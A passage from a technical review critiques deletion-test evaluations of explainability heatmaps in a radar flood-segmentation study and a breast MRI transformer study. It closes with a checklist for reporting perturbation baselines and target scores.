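| V, very low | Dice falls to about 0.3 within the first 10% removed | – | About 0.3 |

No replacement did best everywhere. The minimum did poorly throughout because its heatmaps rank land first and the Dice score hardly changed until the test reached the water. Schlegel and Hänsch conclude that heatmaps that rank water above background better match how the network makes its predictions.

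However, the test is biased towards that conclusion. As printed, the Dice formula covers the whole area of predicted water, including pixels that the test has already replaced, so turning water into land lowers the score by itself. The heatmaps exclude the replaced region, so they rank regions by a different measure. In the example with 100 pixels, the heatmap ranks the land patch first, but replacing the water patch first gives a better result in the deletion test. A useful control would be a map that copies the network's own outline of the water, which would probably do very well on the test without explaining anything.

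Another weakness is that the test compares the output with hand-drawn labels. If a heatmap correctly ranks highest a region that caused a false alarm, removing that region could raise the Dice score, which would count against the heatmap. In group V, the Dice score also rose towards the end of the test. Schlegel and Hänsch attribute this to the removal of counter-evidence, but by then the test had replaced most of the land with the average of water, which might itself make the network predict more water.

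Schlegel and Hänsch are cautious about the good scores for shuffled pixels. Shuffling a patch that contains a narrow stream mixes water with land and destroys the boundary, so the heatmap marks the stream. Deleting the stream then lowers the Dice score, which seems to confirm that water was the evidence, although the heatmap mainly reflects the broken boundary. Each group also averages only about nine images, so small differences between the curves mean little.

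The safest finding for a practitioner is that the network is sensitive to changes along shorelines. Shuffling shows this in every group, and in the *Survey*, filling windows with the average water value also made the shoreline stand out, though with the opposite sign. One heatmap is not enough to report whether the inside of a lake counts for or against the prediction, because the result depends too much on the fill.

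### Breast MRI: the model and the methods

Poolpol and colleagues started with 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They divided the scans into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing, keeping each patient's scans in the same set.

Their classifier was a Medical Slice Transformer, in which a vision transformer encodes each two-dimensional slice of the scan and a second, smaller transformer combines the slices into one prediction. In *Medical Slice Transformer*, Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2024) asked a radiologist to judge 150 attention heatmaps from an earlier version of the model, covering breasts, lungs and knees. The maps marked the right slice in 136 cases and the core of the lesion in 57. The radiologist was judging whether the maps were plausible, which does not show whether the marked areas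 affected the prediction.

The new classifier labelled only 57% of test scans correctly. In the full public dataset, 978 of 1,482 breasts have no lesion (*PRISM-Net*, 2026). If the test scans have the same mix, always answering "no lesion" would be right about 66% of the time. Poolpol and colleagues correctly point out that a heatmap can be faithful to a weak model, but the ranking of methods could still differ for a stronger model.

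They compared seven heatmap methods. Last-layer Attention shows how much the last layer draws on each patch, and Attention Rollout combines the attention weights of all layers. Both give the same map for every class. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR combine attention with the gradients of a class score. GMAR has two versions, which summarise the gradients differently. The other two methods are Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies gradients and activations position by position.

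### Four ways to delete part of a scan

The deletion test removed patches in four ways, 5% at a time. "Black" and "white" were values ten standard deviations below and above the average intensity, outside the range of any test scan. "Minimum" was the lowest intensity in the scan. Attention masking suppresses a patch inside the transformer's attention layers, so it needs no replacement value. The table gives the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better.

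| Heatmap method | Black | Minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| GMAR, first version | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| GMAR, second version | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
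| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout ranks first when the replacement is black, and Grad-CAM ranks first when it is the minimum value or white. The two tie when attention masking is used. With black, HiResCAM does slightly worse than a random order. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the rankings depend strongly on the replacement.

The same two methods lead in all four columns, but their confidence intervals overlap in every column, so the changes in first place could be chance. Comparing the methods scan by scan would be more informative than separate intervals, because the model's confidence falls faster on some scans than on others, whichever heatmap is used.

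The scores in the black column are all between 0.346 and 0.358, so they hardly separate the methods. Each score is an equally weighted average over the three classes. If black patches made the network give the same output for every scan, the three class probabilities would add up to 1 and their average would be 0.333. The actual scores are close to that, as one would expect if a few black patches were enough to overwhelm the network.

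The GMAR figures need checking, because a second table in the paper gives 0.445 and 0.447 instead of 0.412 for the same test with attention masking. The 0.412 and its interval are nearly identical to Grad-SAM's, so they may be a copying error. With the higher figures, GMAR would rank below HiResCAM.

### Why they chose attention masking

Poolpol and colleagues used attention masking for the rest of the study because it removes a patch from the computation without adding an unusual intensity. It also separated the methods best, with a gap of 0.176 between a random order and the best method, compared with 0.009 for black.

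Jain and colleagues found something similar when they scored LIME heatmaps by removing the top-ranked regions and measuring how quickly the predictions changed. When they blacked out regions for a ResNet-50, using the network's own heatmaps changed its predictions about as quickly as using random heatmaps or those from other networks. When they dropped tokens from a vision transformer instead, using its own heatmaps changed its predictions fastest.

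These results give good reason to avoid extreme black, but weaker reason to reject every fixed intensity. Poolpol and colleagues write that with fixed intensities the methods perform similarly to random masking. With the minimum intensity, however, the gap from random masking was 0.153, almost as large as with attention masking. A larger gap also doesn't prove that the ranking is right.

With attention masking, Grad-CAM scored slightly better on insertion than Gradient Attention Rollout, 0.637 against 0.621. The symmetric relevance gain that Blücher and colleagues recommend, insertion minus deletion, is therefore 0.301 for Grad-CAM and 0.285 for Gradient Attention Rollout. Over the first 30% of patches removed, Gradient Attention Rollout did better, with a deletion score of 0.110 against 0.117 for Grad-CAM. The two methods also gave noticeably different maps for breasts without lesions, so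 similar scores don't mean the maps agree.

An attention map can't separate evidence for a malignant lesion from evidence for a benign one, which puts it at a disadvantage when the test follows one class. Poolpol and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient-based maps over all three classes and repeated the comparison. Grad-CAM's deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random, while Last-layer Attention scored 0.407. They infer that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from using the target class. But the averaged maps also count negative gradients as positive, so some of the change may come from losing the sign.

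They also describe their result as consistent with *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (Barekatain and Glocker, 2025), which compared Grad-CAM with Gradient Attention Rollout on blood cell and breast ultrasound images. Barekatain and Glocker write that Grad-CAM did better across all four networks, but in their tables it leads in only four of eight comparisons on deletion and six of eight on insertion. Together, the two studies support Grad-CAM as a reasonable choice, but not as the best one in general.

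For this classifier, a practitioner could reasonably use both leading methods and trust the regions that both mark. A heatmap that falls on a lesion isn't enough to justify trust, since most of the class-specific methods produced such heatmaps for malignant cases and their scores still differed widely.

### A short reporting checklist

Both cases would be hard to interpret without details that papers often leave out. Six items cover most of them.

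| Item | What to report | Example from the two cases |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The exact fill, before and after normalisation, and the network's output for an image made only of that fill | The radar minimum resembled water |
| Region shape | Size, overlap and outline, and whether the score includes the perturbed region | Leaving the region out can reverse a ranking |
| Repeats | The number of random draws and test images, and the variation between them | The flood test had 44 images in five groups |
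| Target score | The class, the pixels it covers, and whether it is a probability or a score before softmax | Averaging Grad-CAM over classes made it nearly random |
| The evaluation's baseline | How the test removes regions, the step size, and the result for a random order | Noise registered as water, and black hid the differences between methods |
| Agreement | Results from at least two schemes that fail in different ways | Three of the flood replacements mostly stood for land |

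Poolpol and colleagues note that it matters whether a test's target score is for the predicted class or the true one, but their description of the method doesn't specify which they used. The classifier was 57% accurate, so the two classes differ for more than four scans in ten.

Papers should report the network's output for a completely removed image before showing any deletion curve, because the curve will end at that output. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) recommends this for networks that read DNA. Scores from different papers shouldn't go into one table, because changing the images, target, fill or steps changes the scores. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) keeps all four the same and recalculates every method's scores.

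When two heatmaps disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest checking that they explain the same output over the same regions, then comparing their baselines, then measuring each map's sampling error. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement between methods. The same sequence of checks applies when two maps agree, since they can match only because they use the same fill.

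*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes a longer scorecard for medical devices that also records the intended users and known failures. The researchers would test whether a heatmap is consistent, then plausible, then faithful, before asking clinicians whether it is useful. This order saves clinicians' time, but testing plausibility before faithfulness could discard the most valuable heatmaps, such as one that shows a classifier relies on patient information in the background of the image.

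Most of the checklist fits in a caption. For a flood heatmap, it might read: "Each 32-pixel square was filled in turn with the image's average land value. Colours show how far the water probability fell, averaged over predicted water outside the square. Squares overlap by half. Outlined regions also rank in the top five when the squares are filled with the average water value instead. The deletion test replaced deleted pixels with shuffled ones, and deleting in random order scored 0.55." The numbers here are invented. A caption like this lets a reader repeat the procedure and see which parts of the map depend on the fill.
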